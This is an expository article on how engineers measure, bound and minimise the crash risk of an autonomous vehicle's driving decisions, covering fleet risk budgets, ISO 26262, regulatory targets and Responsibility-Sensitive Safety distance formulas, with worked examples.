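# Bounding and Minimising the Risk of an Autonomous Vehicle's Decisions

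## What a decision controller does and what a risk bound would be

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself, at least on some roads and in some weather. One part of its software, called the decision controller or behavioural planner, decides when to turn, merge, overtake, yield or stop. Each decision carries some chance of a crash, and the question is how large that chance is and whether anyone can show that it stays below a stated limit.

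About a decade ago, researchers at the PRECISE Center, the University of Pennsylvania's research centre for embedded computing, wrote that there was "no systematic method to bound and minimize the risk" of an autonomous vehicle controller's decisions. Autonomous vehicles had by then driven millions of miles on public roads, yet nobody had certified even a lane change as safe. The researchers' project page, *Driver's License Test for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, is undated, but *APEX* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) presented the group's tool for verifying a vehicle's plans in April 2016.

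The Pennsylvania researchers also wrote that, without such a method, the insurance liability lay entirely with the manufacturer. A proven bound would not necessarily change that, since the manufacturer might still have to pay for the crashes that the bound allows. But an insurer or a court could then compare a crash with a commitment the manufacturer had made in advance.

### From the sensors to the steering

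The decision controller chooses the car's manoeuvres. Perception software first turns camera, radar and lidar (laser range finder) readings into estimates of where the car is, what surrounds it and how fast everything is moving. Prediction software extends those estimates a few seconds into the future, and the decision controller uses the results to pick a manoeuvre. A trajectory planner then turns the manoeuvre into an exact path and speed, and tracking control works the steering, throttle and brakes so that the car follows the path.

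Rodionova, O’Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *An Autonomous Vehicle Control Stack*, called the planning part of this chain the de facto standard and built a small working version of it. Their decision controller passes down a waypoint, the next point for the car to reach. The trajectory planner computes a set of smooth curves towards the waypoint and scores each one on a cost map, a grid in which cells near obstacles have high values. If the lowest score is low enough, the tracker follows that curve. Otherwise the planner returns a failure, and the decision controller tries a nearer waypoint.

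In this design, how close the car passes to an obstacle depends on how the cost falls off around it. Rodionova and colleagues get "aggressive" and "conservative" cars by changing that one setting. The software trades safety against progress, but it contains no probability of a crash, so an engineer could not use it to find the risk or a limit on that risk. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes much the same layer, called the behaviour selector, which picks a path, a position on it about five seconds ahead, and the speed the car should have when it gets there.

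Prediction has been a weak point. The cost maps of Rodionova and colleagues include only the positions of the other cars at each update and don't predict where those cars will go. Daimler and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had an automated Mercedes drive about a hundred kilometres from Mannheim to Pforzheim. According to Iberraken and Adouane's *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the team judged the car's behaviour far inferior to an attentive human's and thought that better interpretation of traffic and better prediction of other road users would narrow the gap.

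Iberraken and Adouane describe the modular chain as the design industry used most. The alternative is a learned driving model, a single neural network that maps sensor data to a path or to controls and has no separate decision controller to inspect.

### Which decisions

The usual terms come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation. It divides driving into strategic effort (whether, when and where to go, and by which route), tactical effort (manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes) and operational effort (split-second corrections to hold a lane or avoid a sudden obstacle). *Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Firoz, 2025), by a doctoral student at the University of York, puts strategic decisions at minutes to hours, tactical ones at seconds to minutes, and operational ones at milliseconds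 to seconds.

The Pennsylvania complaint is about tactical decisions. A poor choice of route rarely hurts anyone directly, and control engineers have long experience with steering corrections. But nobody can judge a tactical decision entirely apart from the layers below it. A car that accelerates briskly may be able to turn safely through a gap that would be dangerous for it with a full load on a wet road. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore built APEX to examine the decision controller and the trajectory planner together, so that engineers could trace how a choice of manoeuvre affects the car's motion.

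The operational design domain is the set of road, speed, weather, time-of-day and traffic conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Any statement about how safe the system's decisions are holds only inside this domain, and conditions can change during a trip, as when rain starts or dirt covers the lane markings. SAE International does not count every such change as an exit from the domain, and the driving system has to determine when conditions have changed enough to require a fallback.

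### Risk, bounds and what remains

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. FAME's *Risk* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, takes this wording from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) takes the same wording from an older guide to safety standards.

Decision risk applies the definition to a single choice, given what the vehicle could know when it made it. Let d stand for the decision, I for that information and h for each harmful outcome that might follow. One common way to combine the two parts is to multiply and add:

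R(d | I) = Σₕ P(h | d, I) × s(h)

Here P is the probability that the outcome follows and s is its severity on some agreed scale. The standard wording is only "combination", so a method may also keep probability and severity separate and, for example, set a much lower limit for fatal crashes.

The "given I" means that a decision is judged by the information available to the car, not by its outcome. A child may run out from behind a parked van into the path of a car whose every choice was reasonable, and a reckless turn may cause no harm. I covers what the car could know, which is a stricter standard than what it did know. If the car could have crept forward a metre and seen past the van, its ignorance is partly the result of its own earlier decision.

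A risk bound is a number β that the risk provably does not exceed, together with the assumptions A under which this holds. In symbols, R(d | I) ≤ β whenever A is true. Suppose one assumption is that no oncoming car accelerates faster than 1 m/s². If a driver accelerates harder than that, the bound does not apply, so a risk above β would not contradict it. β therefore means little without A. A proof that the car never crashes is the special case β = 0, and it depends on its assumptions just as much.

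FAME's *Residual risk* (2024) reproduces the ISO 26262 definition of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safety measures are deployed. This includes the risk when the assumptions behind a bound on a planner's decisions are false, which is one reason the bound differs from the vehicle's residual risk.

Regulators have so far described acceptable risk in words. UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN's regulations on automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The January draft also called for performance at least as good as that of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Someone still has to translate "unreasonable" into a value of β before a bound can show whether a system meets the requirement.

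### Measuring, guaranteeing, choosing

Bounding risk and minimizing it are different tasks, but the Pennsylvania group's own account of its aim runs them together. On a companion page, the PRECISE Center's *Autonomous Vehicle Plan Verification and Execution*, the researchers proposed to bound the risk by ensuring that the vehicle made the best possible decision with the sensor information it had. The best available decision can still be dangerous, so a bound must put a numerical limit on the risk as well as rank the options.

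A method has to measure the risk of each possible decision, such as "turn now" or "wait", before it can bound or minimise that risk, but a measurement alone guarantees little. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports a new planner that made 20 simulated left turns across dense oncoming traffic without a collision. This result is useful for comparing planners, but it is a weak guarantee, because a planner with a 10% chance of crashing on each turn would still complete 20 independent turns without a collision about 12% of the time.

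Guaranteeing a risk bound β means showing that the risk stays under β for every decision the controller may take within its domain, including those that no test covered. A car that stays parked off the road satisfies almost any limit on the risk of its driving decisions because it hits nobody, but it provides no transport.

A controller that only minimised risk could leave the car parked, so the problem has to be written to require progress as well. *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) requires the car to reach a goal region within a fixed time in each scenario, so standing still counts as a failure. The left-turn experiment instead counted deadlocks, which occurred in 5% of the new planner's runs. One rival planner got stuck because it could not work out what the oncoming driver would do, and another always let the approaching car pass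 first. The left-turn paper treats that second planner as overly conservative. Whether it is depends on how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which is a value judgement that people have to make.

A controller can combine risk and progress in at least two ways, which produce different driving. If it minimises risk subject to a deadline, it will wait for the safest gap it expects before time runs out. If it maximises progress subject to R ≤ β, it will take the first gap that meets the limit. Neither helps much in a bad enough position, because every remaining option may exceed β. The bound needed to apply several seconds earlier, to the decision that put the car there.

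Stopping on a live road also carries risk. SAE International defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In its discussion of how to reach that condition, the system weighs the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place.

### A left turn

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours, gives the highest safety load to the unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without its own signal phase. The turning car has to accept a gap in that traffic, stay clear of people in the crosswalks, remain stable through the curve and respect the right of way. Firoz uses the British equivalent, a right turn in front of oncoming vehicles, to show the trade-off between waiting and risk.

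Suppose an autonomous car is stopped at a city junction in daylight, waiting to turn left in a country that drives on the right. The figures are invented but realistic. The light is green, with no arrow. The car's map is accurate, the road is dry, and the car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane from a standstill. Its perception software detects one oncoming car 70 metres away, travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), and nobody in the crosswalk that the autonomous car would cross at the end of the turn. At constant speed the oncoming car arrives in 5 seconds, which on these figures leaves one second to spare.

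Several things are missing from the controller's information:

- The true distance and speed, which may differ from the estimates by up to 3 metres and 1 m/s.
- What the other driver will do. The driver may hold the speed, slow down to let the car in, or accelerate to catch the light.
- Whether something smaller, such as a motorcycle, is travelling out of sight behind the oncoming car.
- Whether someone on the pavement is about to step into the crosswalk.

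The controller can turn now. It can wait at the line for the next gap, which takes time and may use up the whole green phase. It can creep into the junction, which gives the sensors a better view and may draw a reaction from the oncoming driver, but puts the front of the car closer to the lane it has to cross. Or it can give up the turn, drive straight on and leave the route planner to find another route.

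### What any method needs first

To put a number on any of those options, an engineer has to supply four things, whatever technique comes afterwards.

One requirement for a risk bound is a definition of harm. A collision with the oncoming car obviously counts. It is less obvious whether to count a turn that succeeds only because the other driver brakes hard, or a crash further back in the queue caused by that braking. Excluding such cases lowers the measured risk of "turn now" without making the road safer.

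The next component is a model of other road users. In a T-junction scenario close to this one, O'Kelly and colleagues let the other car choose any acceleration between 0 and 1 m/s² at every instant. Their model covers every behaviour in that range without assigning probabilities, but it excludes drivers who brake or accelerate at more than 1 m/s². A probabilistic model might instead assume that seven in ten drivers hold their speed, and the calculated risk would then depend on how that figure was obtained.

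The engineer also needs a model of perception error. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a simulated driving agent trained on correct perception often finished its task but could not cope once the researchers perturbed what it perceived. O'Kelly and colleagues start each car from a set of possible states, so a verified result holds wherever in the set the car really was. This handles a position estimate that is 3 metres off, but not a motorcycle the software never detected, or the mistakes Firoz mentions, such as taking a pedestrian for a cyclist or placing someone on the pavement who is in fact on the road.

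Finally, a risk bound needs a way to add up risk over many decisions. A limit that sounds strict for one left turn may be lax for a fleet that makes a million of them. Engineers may also count decisions differently. If the controller reconsiders the same gap ten times a second while it waits, that could count as one decision or several dozen, and a limit "per decision" would allow a very different total risk in each case.

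## From a crash rate for the fleet to a limit on each decision

Safety targets for automated vehicles usually count crashes per mile or per hour over a whole fleet, but a decision controller at a junction needs a limit for a single turn. Converting one to the other takes only simple arithmetic, but the assumptions used can change the result by a factor of thousands.

### Dividing a crash rate among decisions

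Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars with a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, which it calculates from police records. That is one such crash every 4.8 million miles. Nobody has a standard count of tactical decisions, so assume ten per mile:

0.21 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per mile

2.1 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per decision

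A car that matches the benchmark therefore has an average risk of about 2 in 100 million per decision. The benchmark is 0.10 for Phoenix and 0.39 for San Francisco, which gives risks of about 1 in 100 million and 4 in 100 million respectively. Counting a hundred decisions a mile makes the risk per decision ten times smaller, even though the car's driving is unchanged.

An average does not limit the risk of any particular decision. Suppose that once every thousand miles the controller accepts a gap that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash. These gaps add 10⁻⁴ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per mile, which is less than half the benchmark. If the rest of the driving is very safe, the fleet meets its target, even though accepting each gap carries almost 5,000 times the average risk allowed per decision.

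Making 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ a ceiling for every decision would rule out the gambles. But it would allow the same risk for staying in lane on an empty street, which needs almost none, as for an unprotected left turn, which may need far more. An engineer has to divide the total risk unevenly and justify the division.

### Adding up the risk of many plans

The calculation can also start from the planner. Suppose a planner guarantees that each plan it issues has at most a one in a million chance of a collision, and it issues a new plan ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. The total risk can then be limited with the union bound, a basic rule of probability that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no greater than the sum of their separate chances.

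P(at least one collision in an hour) ≤ 36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.036

The guarantee allows one collision every 28 hours, or about every 700 miles at an average of 25 mph. At that speed, the human benchmark is 5.25 × 10⁻⁶ serious crashes per hour, nearly 7,000 times lower. Many collisions injure nobody seriously, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But no plausible adjustment for this would close the gap, so the bound, though correct, is too loose to be useful.

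For the sum to match the benchmark, the limit on each plan would have to fall to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model of other drivers seems unlikely ever to be accurate enough to support a limit that low. Assuming that the plans fail independently doesn't help either, because it gives an exact probability of 0.0354, almost the same as the sum.

The overlap between successive plans does help. If each plan looks five seconds ahead, fifty plans in a row include any given moment, so the union bound counts a crash at that moment fifty times. Exposure also matters, because for most of an hour nothing is near enough to hit, and a method can treat minor and serious collisions separately. The table applies these corrections in turn, with invented figures.

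| Correction | Assumption it needs | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every plan meets its limit | 0.036 collisions |
| Count each moment once | A plan's risk is spread evenly over its five seconds | 0.00072 collisions |
| Exposure | Only 1% of driving time is near a conflict; elsewhere the risk is at most one in a billion per five seconds | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ collisions |
| Severity | One collision in ten causes serious injury | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes |

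The last figure is about a seventh of the human benchmark, so the same planner now looks respectable rather than absurd. But each step relies on an assumption about the world that needs supporting data. The assumption that risk is spread evenly is the easiest to remove, because the planner can bound the risk of the next tenth of a second of driving instead of the whole plan.

The union bound holds however the events are related, provided that each separate limit is correct. But one error can make the limits for several plans wrong at once. If the perception software has missed a motorcycle, every plan for the next few seconds relies on the same mistake, and the one-in-a-million limit may be wrong for all of them.

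### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers already had a standard, ISO 26262, for deciding how much care a hazard needs. Under it, engineers rate each combination of a hazard and a driving situation on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal ones. Exposure runs from E0 for situations the car almost never meets to E4 for very frequent ones. Controllability, rated up to C3, measures whether an average driver who is fit to drive could avoid the harm.

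If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A sum of 7 gives level A and a sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the part, but it does not limit the probability that a decision goes wrong.

The scheme works well when a person is driving. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper contrasts this system with an ordinary lane-keeping aid. If the aid drifts gently out of lane, the driver will probably correct it, so the hazard gets a mild controllability rating and usually no integrity level. The manufacturer might then accept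 one such failure every 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in road tests. The same rate would be intolerable if nobody were ready to take the wheel.

One fix is to rate every hazard C3, but then controllability adds the same three points to every sum and no longer distinguishes between hazards. Another is to credit the reactions of other road users, which the standard also allows. But crediting an oncoming driver's hard braking would make a bad left turn look less risky.

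In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue that exposure has a similar problem. Engineers can take exposure for a human-driven car from statistics about typical use, but an automated car's own decisions determine which situations it gets into. In their example, a fault limits braking to 4 m/s². With a human driver, who expects full brakes, the fault is a hazard whenever the car approaches a pedestrian at speed. An automated car that knows its brakes are weak can slow down and leave more room, and one that normally avoids braking harder than 3 m/s² will rarely need more braking than the fault allows. Using exposure as an input to the analysis would therefore assume part of what the analysis has to prove.

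ISO 26262 also covers only harm from malfunctions, so it excludes harm from a controller that accepts a short gap exactly as its designers specified. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with weaknesses in the intended behaviour and suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk target down into targets for components. Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do so. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, report the same shortcoming in ISO/PAS 8800, the newer standard for artificial intelligence in cars, which takes the vehicle-level requirements as given.

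### Budgets for situations and incidents

BMW's method fills the gap by working through one hazardous situation at a time. For a short-lived situation, Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities:

injury rate = (rate of the situation) × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Their example is a motorway lane partly blocked by a stopped vehicle. Suppose the car meets one every 50 hours, a rate of 0.02 per hour. Without a reaction it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the designers allow this situation 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the equation gives the permitted probability of wrong behaviour:

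10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter

This limit applies to one response in one situation, which is much closer to what a controller needs than a fleet average. The same example scores E2, C3 and S3 under ISO 26262, which add up to 8 and so give only level B. An engineer who saw only the letter would not learn that the car is allowed to fail once in two million encounters. Werling and colleagues chose their numbers for clarity, so the numbers reveal little about BMW's actual limits.

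Designers may also conclude that the car should not make the decision at all. In another example, the permitted failure rate for automatic lane changes is unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the designers drop lane changes from the product. They accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead without a countermeasure because it is so rare.

This method depends on someone having listed the situations. On a motorway in a traffic jam that is difficult, and in a city the list has no obvious end. Warg and colleagues, from Swedish research institutes and vehicle companies, propose to budget for outcomes instead. Their quantitative risk norm first sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injury or death. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and give each type its own maximum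 frequency. For every consequence class j, the contributions of all incident types k must stay under the limit:

Σₖ f(j, k) < f_max(j)

A small example allocation illustrates this. The figures are per 100 million hours of driving and are invented, except for the 70/30 split between light and more serious injuries in the slowest collisions, which Warg and colleagues also use.

| Incident type | Allowed incidents | Light injury | Serious injury | Death |
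|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 500 | 350 | 150 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h | 40 | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Collides with another vehicle | 300 | 150 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | | 510 | 234 | 9 |
| Limit | | 600 | 300 | 10 |

Suppose testing suggests that the car will have 450 collisions with other vehicles instead of 300. Deaths from those collisions rise to 4.5 and the total to 10.5, which exceeds the limit. The designers can improve the car's behaviour towards other vehicles, or cut the higher-speed collisions with pedestrians and cyclists from 40 to 36, which brings total deaths down to 9.9. With the second option, a problem with other vehicles can lead to a stricter requirement for detecting pedestrians and cyclists.

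The budget also sets a limit for unprotected left turns. If half of the 300 vehicle collisions are allocated to these turns, and the car makes ten of them an hour, the limit is 150 collisions in a billion turns, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per turn. This limit applies to the whole manoeuvre, however many times the controller re-evaluates the gap.

Completeness is easy to achieve here because the incident types cover everything by definition. Showing that the car stays inside each budget is as hard as before, and engineers still have to analyse situations when they design the car. The norm does make the accounting of risk consistent, because it uses frequencies, which engineers have to add up across causes. Under ISO 26262, a requirement at level A can pass to thousands of software elements that each keep level A, although thousands of possible causes add up to more risk than one.

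### How safe is safe enough

All these calculations need a total to divide. One candidate is a positive risk balance, which means that the automated car causes less harm than human drivers would in the same conditions. A German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing in 2017. Werling and colleagues write it as an inequality for each level of injury, with a safety factor k greater than 1:

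k × (rate with the system) < (rate with human drivers)

In their example, people driving manually suffer 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With k = 2, the system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Comparing automated and human drivers "in the same conditions" is difficult. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous kind of road as on the safest. The age and equipment of the cars also matter. A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average human-driven car even if its automated driver makes it more dangerous than it would be with a human driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

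A fixed limit avoids the comparison. A footnote in the European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The Commission's rate equals one death per 250 million miles at 25 mph and one per 600 million at 60 mph, so an hourly limit allows a slow city vehicle more deaths per mile. Divided evenly over ten decisions a mile at 25 mph, the limit is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per decision.

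The same regulation sets requirements for individual manoeuvres. For example, an automated car turning across oncoming traffic must leave enough margin for an oncoming driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². A controller can check this margin at every turn, but the margin is not a probability, and keeping it does not show how many deaths per hour to expect.

The UN's global rules for fully autonomous vehicles set no numerical limit on risk. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules use a comparison with a competent and careful human driver, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal for interpreting it. The proposal treats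 the careful driver as a general concept, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any one approach is better than another.

The UN rules also need time to take effect. The Secretary-General received the version for type approval, Regulation 185, on 28 July, and countries have six months to object to it (United Nations, 2026). In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases and driving competence but no numerical risk limit, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

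Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept that a positive risk balance is necessary but argue that it is not sufficient. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths while every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also imagine one that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. Both fleets have a positive risk balance, but the first moves risk onto a particular group, and the second drives in a way that would count as negligent in a person. Courts judge the crash in front of them and give a driver no credit for saving lives elsewhere.

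Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation made the opposing argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which Koopman and Widen discuss. If automated cars are even 10% safer than human drivers, each year spent waiting for nearly perfect cars leads to more deaths. This is a strong argument against holding back a safer fleet until it is flawless, but a weaker one against limits on risk to particular groups, because a manufacturer can often correct a pattern such as rolling through stop signs without withdrawing the fleet. The two positions conflict only when the correction is slow or expensive and people would die in the meantime.

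The public may demand more than either side. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which people found a self-driving car tolerable if it was four or five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundred times as safe.

Limits for separate groups are harder to check because each group has few crashes. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 57 serious crashes over the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had covered up to June 2026. Split across ten groups, that is fewer than six each on average, and a regulator would struggle to tell a real increase in one group from chance. Injuries of any severity are more common, and Waymo reports reductions in these of 93% for pedestrian crashes, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Those figures show no transfer of risk onto these three groups, but they do not separate out children or road workers.

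A manufacturer can use several kinds of limit at once. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, describe Waymo's acceptance criteria as varying with factors including the possible severity, the car's role in the conflict and the level of aggregation. Warg and colleagues reach a similar view from the design side, writing that a low total of deaths would hardly be acceptable if the engineers had assigned all of them to collisions with children because children were harder to avoid.

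### Risk over a sequence of decisions

A risk budget for a whole turn still has to constrain the choices made during the turn. Koopman and Widen describe a crash modelled on a 2022 robotaxi collision in California. At night, an automated car is about to turn left across a multi-lane road. An oncoming car is speeding in a turn-only lane, and the automated car calculates that the oncoming car must slow down to turn. The oncoming car goes straight instead. The automated car detects that its plan has failed and stops in the other car's lane, and the two collide.

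By then both braking and continuing were dangerous, and judging only the emergency stop would miss the earlier mistake. The controller had relied on the other driver to obey a road marking when nothing in that driver's motion suggested they would. Traffic was probably light at that hour, so waiting would have taken a few seconds.

The risk of a decision therefore has to include the options it leaves open:

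risk of a choice = immediate risk + Σ P(later situation) × (lowest risk still available there)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the left turn has a one in a billion chance of a collision in the first second after the car moves off. In 2% of cases, though, the oncoming driver speeds up to catch the light, and the car's best remaining option then carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. If the risk is otherwise negligible, the total is 10⁻⁹ + 0.02 × 10⁻³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is more than a hundred times the 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ that the allocation above allowed for a turn, but a controller that checked only the next second would approve the turn.

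Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the idea to a whole trip. They divide the trip into time steps, multiply the probability of hitting a pedestrian at each step by the loss it would cause, and add up the results. In a simulated town, the car can use these totals to compare three routes at seven times of day on each day of the week, and avoid the crowded ones before it sets off. Mokhtari and Wagner chose the accident probabilities arbitrarily because they lacked data, so the totals can illustrate how to rank routes but cannot bound the risk of any of them.

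## Writing rules that define a safe decision

A controller cannot use a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per left turn to tell whether the particular gap in front of it is safe. To prove that the controller chooses well, engineers first need a specification, a precise statement of what the car must always or never do. "Drive carefully" is too vague because two engineers could watch the same turn and disagree about whether the car did so. "Never come within two metres of a pedestrian" is precise enough, but a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so a car proven to obey this rule could still hit a wall.

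Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues warn in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* that "safety specification" is a technical term in this field for any rule that some unwanted thing must never happen. "Stay in lane at all times" therefore counts as one, even though a car preparing to turn left often has to change lanes. Engineers have taken their rules mainly from the physics of stopping and from traffic law.

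### A safe gap from worst cases

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed an influential set of physics-based rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They tried to express mathematically the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others.

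Their simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The car behind needs a response time ρ before it reacts, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. With v₁ as the speed of the car behind and v₂ as the speed of the car in front, the smallest safe gap is:

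d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and at most 8 m/s² by the front car. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it reacts and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

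| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B.

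The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The cars start with a safe gap. Before any collision there must be a first moment when the gap becomes too small, and at that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to work. The response therefore ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment.

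Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in the same way. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and they respond in the direction that became unsafe last. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision occurs on a multi-lane road whose lanes share one geometry if every car complies at all times. A car can work out its limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one, which takes little computation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to confirm that the lengthwise rule prevents collisions.

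*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a case that the distance formula misses. The original proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. Suppose a car at 30 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s², comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres. But after 3.5 seconds both vehicles are moving at 6 m/s and the car has gained 23.5 metres on the lorry. If they had started 22 metres apart, they would already have collided, even though the car's calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's. The paper adds a second condition that covers this case.

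### Who chooses the numbers

How well the formula works depends on the values chosen for a, b, B and ρ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high B covers nearly every car on the road but makes the autonomous car treat all traffic ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

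The main industry standard, IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), defines only a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models must consider. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values for those assumptions. According to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

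The 2022 edition of IEEE 2846 is still active, and an amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora but not Mobileye. Government agencies sometimes attend as observers.

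No single set of values would suit every road. Koopman and colleagues, in work funded by Intel, which then owned Mobileye, list the things that change a car's braking: tyre wear, hot or wet brakes, the slope of the road, ice, and bends, where the tyres use some of their grip for turning. The front car may brake on a cleared strip of road while the car behind slides on snow. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate safe gaps from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car has poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car's braking has no upper limit. The longer gap would be impractical on a dry summer road.

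Koopman and colleagues divide the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and work out the worst-case gap for each. The car uses weather data, its map and tests of its own brakes to choose a region, and the proof holds as long as that choice is right. The uncertainty remains, but engineers can try to measure it by finding how often the car selects a dry-road region when it is on ice. They left the mathematics of switching between regions for future work.

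The left turn from the opening section is just as sensitive to the assumptions. The oncoming car is 70 metres away at 14 m/s. In RSS, a car without priority may enter a junction if the car with priority can still stop in time. With the reaction time and braking that the European regulation assumes, the oncoming car needs 54 metres to stop, so RSS permits the turn. If the oncoming driver may also accelerate at 2 m/s² before reacting, as RSS assumes in its worst case, the car needs 71 metres and the turn is not permitted.

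### Blame and harm

A car can follow RSS perfectly and still be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with other vehicles on every side. It cannot stop one of them from steering into it, and it could avoid that position altogether only by not driving. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash. However, decision risk as defined earlier includes injuries to passengers even when another driver is to blame.

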